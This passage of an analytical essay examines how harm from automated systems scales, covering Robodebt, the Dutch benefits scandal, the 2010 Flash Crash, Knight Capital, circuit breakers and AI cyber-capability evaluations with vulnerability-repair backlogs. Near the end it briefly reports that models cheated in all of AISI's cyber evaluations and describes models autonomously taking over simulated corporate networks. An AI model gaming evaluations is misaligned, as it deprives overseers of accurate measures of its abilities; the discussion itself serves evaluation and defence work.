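Suppose, using invented figures, that half of all mismatches are innocent and that staff fail to correct 5% of those. Judging from the pilots, about 60% might go uncorrected under Robodebt, if people who owed nothing were as likely as others not to respond. At 20,000 letters a week, the department would handle 1,040,000 cases a year instead of 20,000.

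| | Cases a year | Innocent | Uncorrected | Wrong debts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old process | 20,000 | 50% | 5% | 500 |
| More cases, same checks | 1,040,000 | 50% | 5% | 26,000 |
| Same cases, checks removed | 20,000 | 50% | 60% | 6,000 |
| More cases, checks removed | 1,040,000 | 50% | 60% | 312,000 |

A forecaster who multiplied the old number of wrong debts by the growth in cases would predict 26,000, a twelfth of the result in the last row. The share of innocent mismatches is the same in every row. In April 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, also found that in practice the new system did not produce significantly more mismatches than the manual process had, according to Computerworld's *Ombudsman* (2017).

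The table is only a rough guide to the real increase, because it compares letters with finished reviews and because the department paused the system in January 2017, about four months into the full rollout. The share of innocent people probably rose as well, since the old process had focused on the strongest cases.

The two changes were also connected. Checking a million files by the old method would have taken about 52 times as many staff, so the cost of the checks had limited the number of cases. The department could handle that many cases only by dropping most of the checks, and the savings it had promised depended on keeping staff out of the process. Anyone who multiplies the volume while holding the error rate constant is assuming that the agency will pay for 52 times as much checking.

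The government's savings forecast had a similar flaw. The department identified 866,857 mismatches over three financial years and expected to save $1.1 billion, or about $1,270 per mismatch. The Royal Commission thought officials had assumed that so many mismatches must mean a lot of debt. But a mismatch was not necessarily an overpayment, and staff had already reviewed each year's 20,000 or so most promising files, which had probably yielded most of the money.

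### Phone lines, appeals and legal aid

People who could not resolve a debt online sought help elsewhere. A news report archived by the AI Incident Database says that 28 million calls to Centrelink got a busy signal in a year, and that some people called hundreds of times. It blames the long waits on the missing phone number. The total includes repeated attempts and calls about every kind of benefit, so it indicates how strained the phone lines were but not how many people had false debts.

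Formal complaints gave almost no sign of the scale of the problem. The Ombudsman received 331 complaints about these debts between November 2016 and March 2017, according to an answer published by the Parliament of Australia. That is about one for every 300 people with an averaged debt in January. An official judging the scheme by complaints would have thought it worked well, but people who can't get through on the phone or don't understand how a debt arose find it hard to complain.

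Some people appealed their Robodebt debts to a tribunal and won. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* refers to numerous rulings against income averaging, yet the scheme continued until 2019. A successful appeal cancelled one person's debt but left the calculation in use for everybody else, whereas one software update could reach Waymo's whole fleet. The Royal Commission later recommended that officials tell senior staff about significant rulings, and that the tribunal publish those with wider implications.

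Victoria Legal Aid challenged Robodebt in the Federal Court, representing Madeleine Masterton and then Deanna Amato. Amato's case established in November 2019, more than three years after the full rollout, that the scheme was unlawful. The Royal Commission asked the government to consider the value of such work when it next set funding for legal aid and community legal centres. A legal challenge is slow, but it can remove a faulty rule for everyone, which thousands of separate complaints may fail to do.

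The Ombudsman could have stopped the scheme sooner, but he concluded in April 2017 that it complied with the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that a senior official had intentionally misled his office during the investigation. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not comply with the law, and the Ombudsman received that advice with a false explanation of why it no longer applied. An outside check offers weak protection if it depends on information from the agency it is checking.

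### The number of people and the cost

The New Daily (2023) put the number of victims at 433,000, of whom 381,000 had paid more than $750 million between them. Some of them did owe money. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) has a category for people whose debt, when the department recalculated it with better evidence, was at least as large as the amount it had collected. The department still had no right to raise these debts from averages alone, so more debts were unlawful than were false.

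The government refunded the money and, in a first settlement, paid $112 million in compensation. Evidence from the Royal Commission then led lawyers to challenge that settlement as too small. On 23 June 2026 the Federal Court approved a further $548.5 million, including $475 million in compensation. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) reports about 125,000 registered claimants and a total cost to the government of more than $2.4 billion.

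The $2.42 billion total does not measure harm, because nearly three quarters of it appears to be money that the government had unlawfully claimed. The Nightly's *Robodebt scandal* gives $1.76 billion for the debts that the government gave up, and the two settlements add about $660 million. The settlements are a closer measure of the damage, but they include lawyers' fees and administration, and much of the suffering has no obvious dollar value.

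The average also doesn't show how much the harm varied. The $475 million averages $3,800 per claimant, before the company that funded the case takes its share. Under the proposed terms, most people who had paid a false debt could expect a fixed payment of between $750 and $1,750. Someone with a physical or psychiatric injury could claim up to $50,000, and a separate category covers people bereaved by a death to which a debt had contributed.

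Compensation is also slow. Gordon Legal, the law firm administering the settlement, expects to make fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027 and to start paying individually assessed claims in mid-2028, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Netherlands had a comparable scandal, but it involved a different use of software. Between 2005 and 2019, the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused about 26,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud, by an early count, and more victims have come forward since. Many parents had to repay tens of thousands of euros.

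From 2013 the authority used a risk-scoring system to choose which claims to examine. The system ranked claims by how likely they were to contain errors, and not having Dutch nationality could raise the score. Officials reviewed the claims with the highest scores, but they received no reasons for the scores, so they knew only that the system had flagged a claim.

The debts were so large because of an all-or-nothing rule. Parents had to pay part of their childcare costs themselves, and the authority could reclaim the entire benefit if they could not prove they had paid their full share. If a parent received €10,000 in benefits and could not account for €400, the authority could reclaim all €10,000, which is 25 times what a proportionate rule might have required. Parents could appeal, but the highest administrative court upheld this reading of the law until October 2019.

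In the multiplication model, the risk scores affected which families the authority investigated, and the repayment rule set the severity of the harm. The authority would still have ruined some families without the scores, though it would have selected different families to investigate, probably with less discrimination. Without the repayment rule, it would have treated families with foreign backgrounds just as unfairly, but most would have had much smaller debts. The authority had also been demanding these repayments for years before it had the risk-scoring system, so the software cannot explain the whole scandal.

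The Dutch government promised victims of the benefits scandal a flat payment of €30,000 in late 2020, but it has still not finished compensating them. In 2026 the cabinet includes a state secretary, Sandra Palmen, whose job is to put the scandal right. As a lawyer at the tax authority in 2017, she warned in an internal memo that the authority had wronged parents and should compensate them.

### Was Robodebt an AI failure?

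One objection to using Robodebt in a discussion of AI is that it relied on simple arithmetic, dividing annual income by 26 to estimate fortnightly income. The lawyer Raymond Sun says in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* that it was "not technically an AI system", although he thinks its lesson about keeping a human in the loop still applies. The Australian Academy of the Humanities argues that the failure resulted from decisions about who should carry the burden, not simply from automation.

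The objection is right about the cause. Officials chose an unlawful method and went ahead despite legal advice. An early version of the scheme in 2015 used staff instead of the online system and still raised debts from tax data when people didn't respond. Robodebt therefore provides no evidence about how often a modern AI system would misjudge someone's income, and it is a mistake to multiply Robodebt's error rate to predict the errors of more powerful AI.

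But it is good evidence about what happens to errors after a system makes them. In the invented example above, removing the checks raised the uncorrected share from 5% to 60%, which multiplied the harm per case by 12. That factor would be the same whether a neural network or a clerk made the original mistake. A new system would have to make a twelfth as many mistakes to keep the harm per case the same. If it made half as many, it would look like a clear improvement in testing, yet it would do six times as much harm per case.

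Automation need not remove checks. Software could request pay records from employers or flag people whose earnings varied too much to average, and staff freed from routine cases could spend longer on difficult ones. To predict whether an agency will keep its checks, a forecaster should look at how it expects to save money as well as how accurate the system is. Robodebt's plan relied on reducing human involvement, and people in the government knew this before the first letter went out.

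### Who can change the decision

In November 2019, the department restored a check by telling staff it would no longer raise a debt based only on its own averaging. The Royal Commission recommended that people affected by automated decisions have a clear way to seek review, that agencies let independent experts examine their algorithms, and that the government consider setting up a body to audit automated decision systems.

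An opinion piece in The New Daily (2026) argues that little has come of this, and describes newer automated assessments in which even a tribunal can only order the system to assess the person again. Repeating an assessment can catch a random error, such as a mistyped number, but not a faulty rule. The averaging calculation would produce the same $5,525 debt every time it processed the unemployed woman's $26,000. The Dutch officials could in principle reach a different conclusion from the computer, but they lacked the information to do it well. A reviewer needs the evidence, the authority to overrule the system, and enough time for each case.

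In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, law professor Terry Carney is more positive about the reforms. He finds that they protect individual rights better than before but do little about the structural causes of harm. A right to review protects people less if an agency can still raise a million debts more easily than they can contest them.

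## Trading algorithms: losses from interaction, and pauses built to contain them

Officials deliberately removed Robodebt's checks, but in a financial market the buyers who normally absorb a large sale can withdraw within minutes without anyone having planned it. This happened in the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when the main American share indices, already down more than 4% that day, fell another 5% to 6% in a few minutes and recovered almost as quickly. The official explanation does not require any trading program to have malfunctioned.

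### The afternoon of 6 May 2010

That explanation comes from *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff of the CFTC and SEC, the American regulators of futures and shares. A blog post, Can Turtles Fly's *Flash Crash report released* (2010), reproduces most of the report's summary. Investors were already nervous about European government debt when the crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Waiting buy orders for E-minis had fallen from nearly $6 billion early that morning to $2.65 billion by 2:30 pm.

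At 2:32 a fund company, which Mother Jones (2010) names as Waddell & Reed, began to sell 75,000 contracts worth about $4.1 billion to protect itself against a fall in the shares it held. Its program aimed to sell at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, and sold all the contracts in 20 minutes. In a similar sale within the previous year, the company had used human traders and programs that did consider price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts had taken more than five hours to sell.

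High-frequency traders, whose programs trade very quickly and rarely hold anything for long, probably bought the first contracts. They soon began reselling them.

| Time (Eastern) | Event | E-mini price |
|---|---|---|
| 2:32 | The fund's program starts selling | Already well down on the day |
| 2:41–2:44 | High-frequency traders sell about 2,000 of the 3,300 contracts they have built up | Falls about 3% |
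| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | They pass contracts rapidly back and forth | Falls another 1.7%, to 1,056 |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange pauses trading for five seconds | No trades |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes | Steadies, then rises |
| 3:08 | | Nearly back to its level before the drop |

The fund's program sold more when volume rose, which was a mistake that afternoon because high volume did not mean that the market could absorb more sales. In the 14 seconds before the pause, high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. A program that sells 9% of volume would sell about 2,430 more contracts over the next minute in response to that trading. By then, buyers' waiting orders had shrunk to about $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level.

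The fall spread to shares when traders bought cheap E-minis and sold the matching shares. Many firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell shares had programs that paused automatically after a sharp price move. Their staff then had to work out whether the prices were real, whether exchanges would cancel the trades, and whether there had been a disaster they hadn't heard about. Some firms came back with worse prices or smaller orders, and a significant number withdrew completely. Pausing was a sensible precaution for each firm, but so many pausing at once removed buyers when sellers most needed them.

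Some orders to sell at any price were then filled at "stub quotes", absurd prices that firms post only because they have to quote something. A few shares sold for a penny, and others for $100,000. More than 20,000 trades, in over 300 securities, were at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier, and the exchanges later cancelled them. But over 98% of the shares traded in those 20 minutes sold within 10% of their earlier price.

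The size of the fund's sale cannot by itself explain the crash. Its program sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45 and the other 40,000 in the next six minutes, while prices were rising. The main difference was that buyers had returned by then.

### Normal behaviour in an abnormal market

*The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, examines every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, with data that identify the account on each side. It uses the first three days to pick out 16 high-frequency accounts, and finds no change in how these accounts responded to price changes during the crash. On all four days, high-frequency traders together never held more than about 4,000 contracts and slower market makers never held more than 1,500, far too few to absorb a sale of 75,000.

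So an engineer who had watched the high-frequency programs on 5 May would have seen roughly what they did on 6 May, and would have had no reason to expect a crash. The limit on their holdings was visible in advance, but it mattered only when somebody tried to sell far more than that in a hurry. (The slower market makers did change their behaviour during the crash.)

People still disagree about how to divide the blame. An earlier version of the paper by Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it. Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, found "no one culprit" in the statement *Crash Cart* (2010). In 2015 American authorities charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his home in London, with placing large orders that he meant to cancel, and he pleaded guilty the next year. It is unclear how much his orders contributed to the crash. For a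 forecaster, the exact shares of blame matter less than the fact that several programs with different owners and purposes made one another's effects worse. Unlike a faulty update in every Waymo car, this problem does not require identical software.

### How one sale becomes ten

A simple calculation shows how much interaction can add. Suppose each sale lowers the price and so triggers further sales worth a fraction *f* of it. A first sale of $100 million triggers $100 million × *f*, which triggers $100 million × *f*², and so on. If *f* is below 1, the total is

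total sales = first sale × (1 + *f* + *f*² + …) = first sale ÷ (1 − *f*)

| *f* | Total sales, as a multiple of the first |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.95 | 20 |
| 0.99 | 100 |

As *f* approaches 1, the total grows without limit. If *f* is 1 or more, selling continues until something outside the calculation stops it, such as new buyers, an exchange pausing trading, or sellers running out of things to sell.

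Testing each program separately cannot reveal *f*, because *f* depends on how the other programs respond and how many buyers are waiting. Even a program with no errors can contribute to a high *f*. The multiplier also makes it unsafe to predict losses by scaling up past ones. Suppose doubling the number of similar programs raises *f* from 0.45 to 0.9. Total selling then rises from 1.8 times the first sale to ten times. A forecaster who expected selling only to double would predict a little over a third of the true amount. Adding programs need not raise *f*, though, because many programs buy when prices fall, which lowers *f*.

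*f* is hard to measure even after a crash. From 2:32 to 2:45 the fund sold about 35,000 contracts, while all the investors who were reducing their holdings that day, apparently including the fund, sold more than 80,000. If the fund's sales had triggered all the others, the multiple would be about 2.3 and *f* about 0.56. But some of the others were surely selling because of the news from Europe, and these figures leave out the high-frequency traders. The fraction also changes during a crash, rising as buyers withdraw and falling once prices are low enough to bring them back.

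### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a broker that handled about 10% of trading in American shares, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. This time the cause was a software fault, which the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes in detail.

Knight was installing new code on eight servers, and a technician missed one. The new code reused a switch that had once turned on an old function called Power Peg, and on the missed server it still did. Power Peg used to stop sending orders once it had bought or sold enough shares, but in 2005 Knight had moved the code that counted them and had not retested the rest. So the server kept sending orders, turning 212 customer orders into four million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want, and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own.

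Knight had several chances to limit the damage. Its systems sent staff 97 emails with the words "Power Peg disabled" before the market opened, but these were not designed as alerts and nobody acted on them. The account where the unwanted shares accumulated had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it did not stop new orders.

The losses took Knight to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013), and the firm merged with a rival the following year. Some other traders got worse prices than they should have, and some got better ones, because 37 stocks moved more than 10% in price while Knight accounted for over half the trading in them. No general crash followed. One likely reason is that Knight was buying some stocks and selling others in similar amounts, so it did not push the whole market one way.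 Other firms could also profit by taking the opposite side of its trades.

The multiplication model fits a failure like Knight's much better than it fits the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010. A firm can estimate how often its software installations go wrong, and it can cap the loss from each failure by setting limits that automatically stop trading. Such a cap at Knight would not have helped in the Flash Crash, where the danger came from interaction between firms.

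### Pauses that apply to everyone

The five-second pause in the Flash Crash was an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, where the E-mini trades. According to Kirilenko and colleagues, it is meant to interrupt cascades of stop orders, which are instructions to sell once the price falls to a chosen level. If a cascade would move the E-mini by more than six index points, the exchange stops all trades for five seconds. Traders can still place, change or cancel orders during the pause. Trading then resumes with an auction that sets a single starting price.

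In the calculation, a pause briefly makes *f* zero, because no sale can trigger another. It also gives buyers time to arrive, as they did on 6 May, when prices steadied as soon as trading resumed. One case cannot prove that the pause caused the recovery, since buyers might have returned anyway at such low prices, but the timing suggests that it did. Unlike the earlier pauses by individual firms, this one stopped buyers and sellers together.

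American share markets already had "circuit breakers" to halt all trading after a very large fall, but none triggered during the Flash Crash of May 2010, as Benzinga's *SEC Report* notes. Regulators first added a breaker for single stocks, which CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) describes as a five-minute halt for any covered stock whose price moved 10% within five minutes. From 2013, price bands replaced it. These block trades more than a set percentage away from a stock's average price over the previous five minutes. The limit is 5% for most large stocks during most of the day. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in the stock pauses for five minutes. Regulators also lowered the thresholds for halting the whole market to falls of 7%, 13% and 20% in the S&P 500. The new 7% threshold would have caused a halt during the Flash Crash.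 Falls of 7% and 13% cause 15-minute halts, except late in the day, and a fall of 20% closes the market until the next day.

### August 2015, January 2016 and March 2020

The price bands worked poorly in their first test, on 24 August 2015. As worries about China drove shares down at the opening, the bands caused 1,278 halts in 471 stocks and funds. Many of these were exchange-traded funds, which hold baskets of shares. Traders normally keep a fund's price close to the value of the shares it holds, but they could not do so with confidence while some of those shares were halted or had not yet opened. Some funds briefly fell far more than the shares they held. A safeguard designed for single stocks had therefore made related securities harder to price. The exchanges later revised their rules for reopening after a halt.

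The market-wide circuit breakers did better in March 2020, when the pandemic sent prices down. On four days, the 9th, 12th, 16th and 18th, the S&P 500 fell 7% and triggered a 15-minute halt, but it never reached the next threshold of 13%. An industry working group concluded in 2021 that the halts had calmed trading without doing harm, though nobody can compare those days with the same days without halts. A pause can interrupt selling that feeds on itself, but prices kept falling over the month, closing 12% down on 16 March, because investors had good reason to think companies were worth less.

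A badly designed pause can bring selling forward. A trader who expects a halt may sell early to avoid being locked in, which pushes the price towards the threshold. Economists call this the magnet effect. In January 2016, China introduced a circuit breaker that paused trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. On 4 January, its first day of use, prices fell 5%, and within minutes of reopening they were down 7%. The same thing happened even faster on 7 January, and regulators suspended the breaker that night. Bad economic news and the expected end of a ban on sales by large shareholders were also driving prices down, so the breaker was probably not the only cause. But its thresholds were only two points apart, compared with six for the first two American thresholds, so anyone still holding shares after the first halt had a strong reason to sell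 at once.

### Will AI models trade alike?

Financial regulators worry that AI could increase this kind of interaction. In October 2025, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national regulators, published *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector*. According to Insurance Journal (2025), the FSB warned that institutions could behave like a herd if too many of them use the same models and specialised hardware. The Bank of England had raised a similar concern in April, that firms using AI might take the same positions and then react in the same way under stress.

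These warnings are about what could happen, but the changes observed so far are much more modest. Oezcan (2025), of the secretariat of the Financial Stability Board (FSB), told a seminar in Helsinki that the growth in AI use was "not yet transformational". The FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a consultation from June, reports that trading firms use older forms of machine learning in algorithmic and high-frequency trading. It found "little evidence at present" of generative AI trading entirely by itself, although firms are exploring agents that scan the news, produce trading signals and prepare orders. It repeats the concern about herding and adds that several agents may interact in ways nobody anticipated.

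In August 2026 Andrew Bailey, chair of the Financial Stability Board and governor of the Bank of England, told finance ministers in a letter that frontier AI was among the most pressing emerging risks. InvestmentNews' *Global finance leaders warned that AI poses systemic risk to markets* (2026) picks out high share prices, borrowing by small investors and cyberattacks from his and other regulators' warnings. These dangers don't include AI models making similar trades, so his letter is weak evidence that regulators have seen this happen.

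Shared models could raise *f*. If ten firms use different models and one sells, some of the others may see a bargain and buy, whereas ten firms using the same model may all sell. But firms with the same model can still trade differently, because they have different holdings, limits and instructions. The programs in the Flash Crash also did not need a common model to make one another's selling worse, so a regulator who only counted how many firms use each model would miss part of the risk.

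A better test would run many firms' models together in a simulated market, introduce a large sale, and measure how much selling follows. Regulators would need to know which models firms use, what they hold and how they would react, and they are far from knowing this. In 2025, the Financial Stability Board described its members' monitoring of AI as at an "early stage" and listed market correlations among the dangers that are particularly hard to track because data are limited, according to Insurance Journal's *AI’s Growth Leaves Financial Regulators Struggling to Catch Up* (2025).

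## Software vulnerabilities: abrupt gains in capability and limited time to repair

Regulators can study market crashes from before trading algorithms existed, but forecasters had less evidence about whether an AI model could take over a company's computer network without human help. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, built a simulated attack to find out. No model had completed it before April 2026, but by May one model had completed it in six out of ten attempts. Forecasters could not have predicted this by multiplying the earlier success rate, which was zero.

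### How a small improvement can have a large effect

A long task can go from nearly always failing to usually succeeding while the skill behind it improves only a little. Suppose an attack has *n* steps, the attacker must complete all of them in order, and each step succeeds with probability *p*. Then

chance of completing the attack = *p*^*n*

AISI's simulated attack has 32 steps, so *n* is 32.

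| Chance of success at each step | Chance of completing all 32 steps |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.08% |
| 0.90 | 3% |
| 0.95 | 19% |
| 0.98 | 52% |
| 0.99 | 73% |

Raising *p* from 0.90 to 0.99 makes each step 10% more likely to succeed, but it makes the whole attack about 21 times as likely to succeed. At 0.90, ten attempts would all fail about 70% of the time, and an analyst who saw this might reasonably report that the model couldn't carry out the attack. The next model could have a *p* of 0.98 and succeed about half the time.

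The calculation assumes that the steps are equally hard, that they succeed or fail independently, and that the attacker gets one try at each. If the attacker can instead try each step twice, and the second try is as likely to succeed as the first, a *p* of 0.90 becomes 1 − 0.1² = 0.99, and the chance of completing the attack rises from 3% to 73% with the same model. So a larger computing budget, by allowing retries, can have the same effect as a better model.

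For the same average success rate per step, an attack is usually less likely to succeed if some steps are harder than others. If 31 steps always succeed and one succeeds 10% of the time, the attack succeeds 10% of the time. The average step succeeds 97% of the time, and an attack with 32 equal steps and the same average would succeed about 40% of the time. But an attack with one hard step can also become possible suddenly, because a model that masters that step will succeed every time.

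### AISI's simulated network

The simulation, called "The Last Ones", imitates a corporate network of about 20 machines. The model starts with access to the network and must gain full control of it, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the simulation, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

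AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported in May that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the simulation "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts. The new version also completed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones three times in ten.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by AISI and its American counterpart, reports that by August the most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps, and the best two had finished in 6 and 7 of their 10 attempts. Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, averaged 17 steps and finished once.

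These scores provide a rough test of the *p*^*n* calculation. If every step has the same chance of success and the first failure ends the attempt, the average number of steps completed is *p* + *p*² + … + *p*³². We can therefore work out *p* from a model's average, then use *p* to calculate how many complete attacks to expect in ten attempts.

| Model | Average steps | Implied *p* | Expected completions in ten | Actual completions |
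|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0.953 | 2.2 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 0.958 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | 22 | 0.976 | 4.6 | 3 |
| Leading American models, August | 28.5 | 0.993 | 8.0 | 6 and 7 |

Between the first row and the last, the implied chance of success at each step rises by only four percentage points, while completions go from none to more than half. The calculation reproduces this pattern but predicts too many completions in every row. Ten attempts is a small sample, so chance could explain any one of the gaps, but they all go in the same direction. The likely reason is that some steps are much harder than others, since a model that always reaches step 20 and then gets stuck has a good average but never finishes.

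Small gains in skill may not be the whole explanation. AISI also estimates the length of cybersecurity task, in human working time, that models can complete 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised that to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then far exceeded both trends, and AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every try, so those tasks can no longer measure how good it is. The underlying skill probably jumped in the spring of 2026, and testing it with a chain of 32 steps made the jump look larger.

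The simulation is also easier than a real attack because it has no staff watching the network, no defensive software, and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access. AISI has since reported cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations, which is another reason not to treat a score as an exact measure of skill.

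Defenders can also take advantage of long chains, because many weak alarms can together stop most attacks. Suppose each of the 32 steps has a 5% chance of setting off an alarm that ends the attack. Only 19% of attacks that would otherwise succeed then get through, and the success rate of a model with a *p* of 0.99 falls from 73% to 14%. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that a newer OpenAI model could consistently exploit serious flaws in a range of targets but could not break into fully hardened ones. However, many real networks are not fully hardened, and OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face's in July.

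### Mythos and the open-source maintainers

Attackers often break into computer systems through vulnerabilities, flaws in software that let someone steal data or take control. The skill used to find these flaws also lets defenders find and repair them. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, it kept the model from the public and gave it to organisations that build or maintain important software, so that they could look for flaws before attackers had an equally capable tool. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* names Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation among the first partners and mentions over 40 further organisations. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

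The partners very quickly found more than 10,000 flaws rated high or critical in severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May. Anthropic had also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse and which often depend on volunteers. The model flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of the 6,202 and found that 91% of those were real and 62% deserved the high or critical rating.

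In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. AISI's independent results show that Mythos was ahead of other models in April at carrying out long attacks, but that is a different skill from finding flaws. Schneier also correctly noted that almost none of the flaws had patches (corrections to the software), which he found "weird", and objected that Anthropic would not release the details.

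Anthropic publishes a running count of the flaws it has disclosed to open-source maintainers. Openwall (2026), which hosts a security mailing list, recorded the May figures, and Anthropic (2026) gives the November ones.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws disclosed | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Known to have a patch | 97 | 629 |
| Share with a known patch | 6% | 12% |
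| Without a known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The number of disclosed flaws without a known patch tripled, even though the share with one doubled. Over those 23 weeks, disclosed flaws grew by about 149 a week and known patches by about 23 a week. The true gap is probably smaller, because Anthropic doesn't learn of every patch. Many of the newer reports were also not yet overdue, since maintainers customarily get 90 days before a flaw becomes public. Duplicates also affect the totals. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the company found in November that many of its reports repeated one another.

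The security company VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is harsher. It counts only 217 of 37,966 findings marked as fixed, with just 15 new fixes since September. Anthropic's own count of patches is nearly three times as high, and the reason for the difference is unclear. Anthropic says it has disclosed 5,087 findings, so most of the 37,966 have apparently not reached anyone who could fix them. Even so, neither count is evidence that open-source maintainers are keeping up.

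Several maintainers have told Anthropic that they are severely short of capacity, and a few asked the company to send its reports more slowly because they needed time to design patches. They were already receiving large numbers of poor reports that other people had generated with AI.

Wrong reports take as much time to check as correct ones. VulnCheck says that a free scanning service from Anthropic leaves maintainers to check its reports, and that curl, a widely used program for transferring data, found that 19 of 34 published reports (56%) did not describe vulnerabilities. If a team has time to examine 100 reports a week and 56% are wrong, it examines 44 real flaws. If 6% are wrong, roughly the error rate Anthropic claims for findings that experts have checked, it examines 94. When Anthropic doesn't check reports first, some of the work therefore falls to volunteers.

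### How delays grow

The queue formula for the team that reviews ChatGPT alerts, 1 ÷ (capacity − load), also gives a rough estimate of how long a software flaw waits for a fix. If a team can handle 100 reports a week and receives 50, it fixes each one in a fiftieth of a week on average, or about three and a half hours. If it receives 99, the average is a full week, so not quite doubling the reports makes the delay 50 times as long. The average number of open reports, which is the arrival rate multiplied by the average delay, rises from one to 99.

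At 100 or more the formula no longer works, because the backlog and the delay both grow every week. Open-source projects, taken together, seem to be in this position. At 23 patches a week, they would need almost four years to work through the 4,458 flaws without a known patch, even if Anthropic never sent another. This estimate is crude because each project has its own queue and maintainers will reject some reports instead of patching them. Sensible maintainers also fix the most dangerous flaws first, so those will wait less than average.

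Anthropic said in May that high or critical flaws took two weeks to patch on average, but only 75 of the 530 it had disclosed had patches by then. If the average covers only finished patches, it leaves out the slow ones and would almost certainly be short so early in the project.

A patch also protects only the people who install it. When Waymo found a fault in its software, it could update every car in its fleet itself. Mythos found a serious flaw in wolfSSL, a security library used by billions of devices. wolfSSL now has a patch, but the companies that make those devices still have to build it into their products and get it to their customers.

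So far attackers seem to have made little use of the flaws Anthropic found. VulnCheck traced 442 entries in the public catalogue of known flaws to the company and identified two that attackers had exploited, a rate of 0.45%. Two is a minimum, because some attacks go unnoticed. Applying the rate to all 5,087 disclosed flaws gives about 23 that attackers would exploit. But the rate comes from months in which few attackers had a model like Mythos and details of many of the unpatched flaws were still secret. It could rise steeply if attackers become able to find the same flaws themselves.

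### Faster repair

AI can increase the capacity to repair software as well as the number of flaws that need repair. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. Companies using the commercial tool Claude Security patched more than 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks, or about 700 a week. That is 30 times the known patching rate for flaws Anthropic reported in open-source software. The companies were using Claude Opus 4.7, a model anyone could buy.

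Anthropic attributes the difference largely to the fact that the companies were repairing their own code, while open-source fixes usually have to go through volunteers and a formal disclosure process. The figures come from the seller of the tool and don't show how serious the 2,100 flaws were. But the explanation is plausible, and it suggests that open-source projects lack people with the time and authority to approve changes more than they lack ideas for changes, in which case paying maintainers would help more than better models would.

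Most of the other evidence also comes from organisations repairing their own systems. AISI spent two weeks using several models to look for configuration mistakes in its research platform, and found and fixed several real ones. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), many partners now use Mythos to write patches and to check new code before they release it, which keeps some flaws from adding to the repair backlog.

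Extra capacity helps most when a team is near its limit. If the team that receives 99 reports a week doubles its capacity to 200, its average delay falls from a week to about an hour and 40 minutes. For a team that receives 150 reports a week and can handle 23, doubling capacity only slightly slows the growth of the backlog.

Developers can also reduce the amount of code an attacker can reach. TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues* describes how Anthropic's research led to a change in OpenSSH, a program administrators use to log in to remote machines. With one design change instead of hundreds of patches, the maintainers made about 20% of the code in version 10.6 unreachable for anyone who has not logged in. This protects against flaws in that code that nobody has found yet.

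### The adaptation buffer

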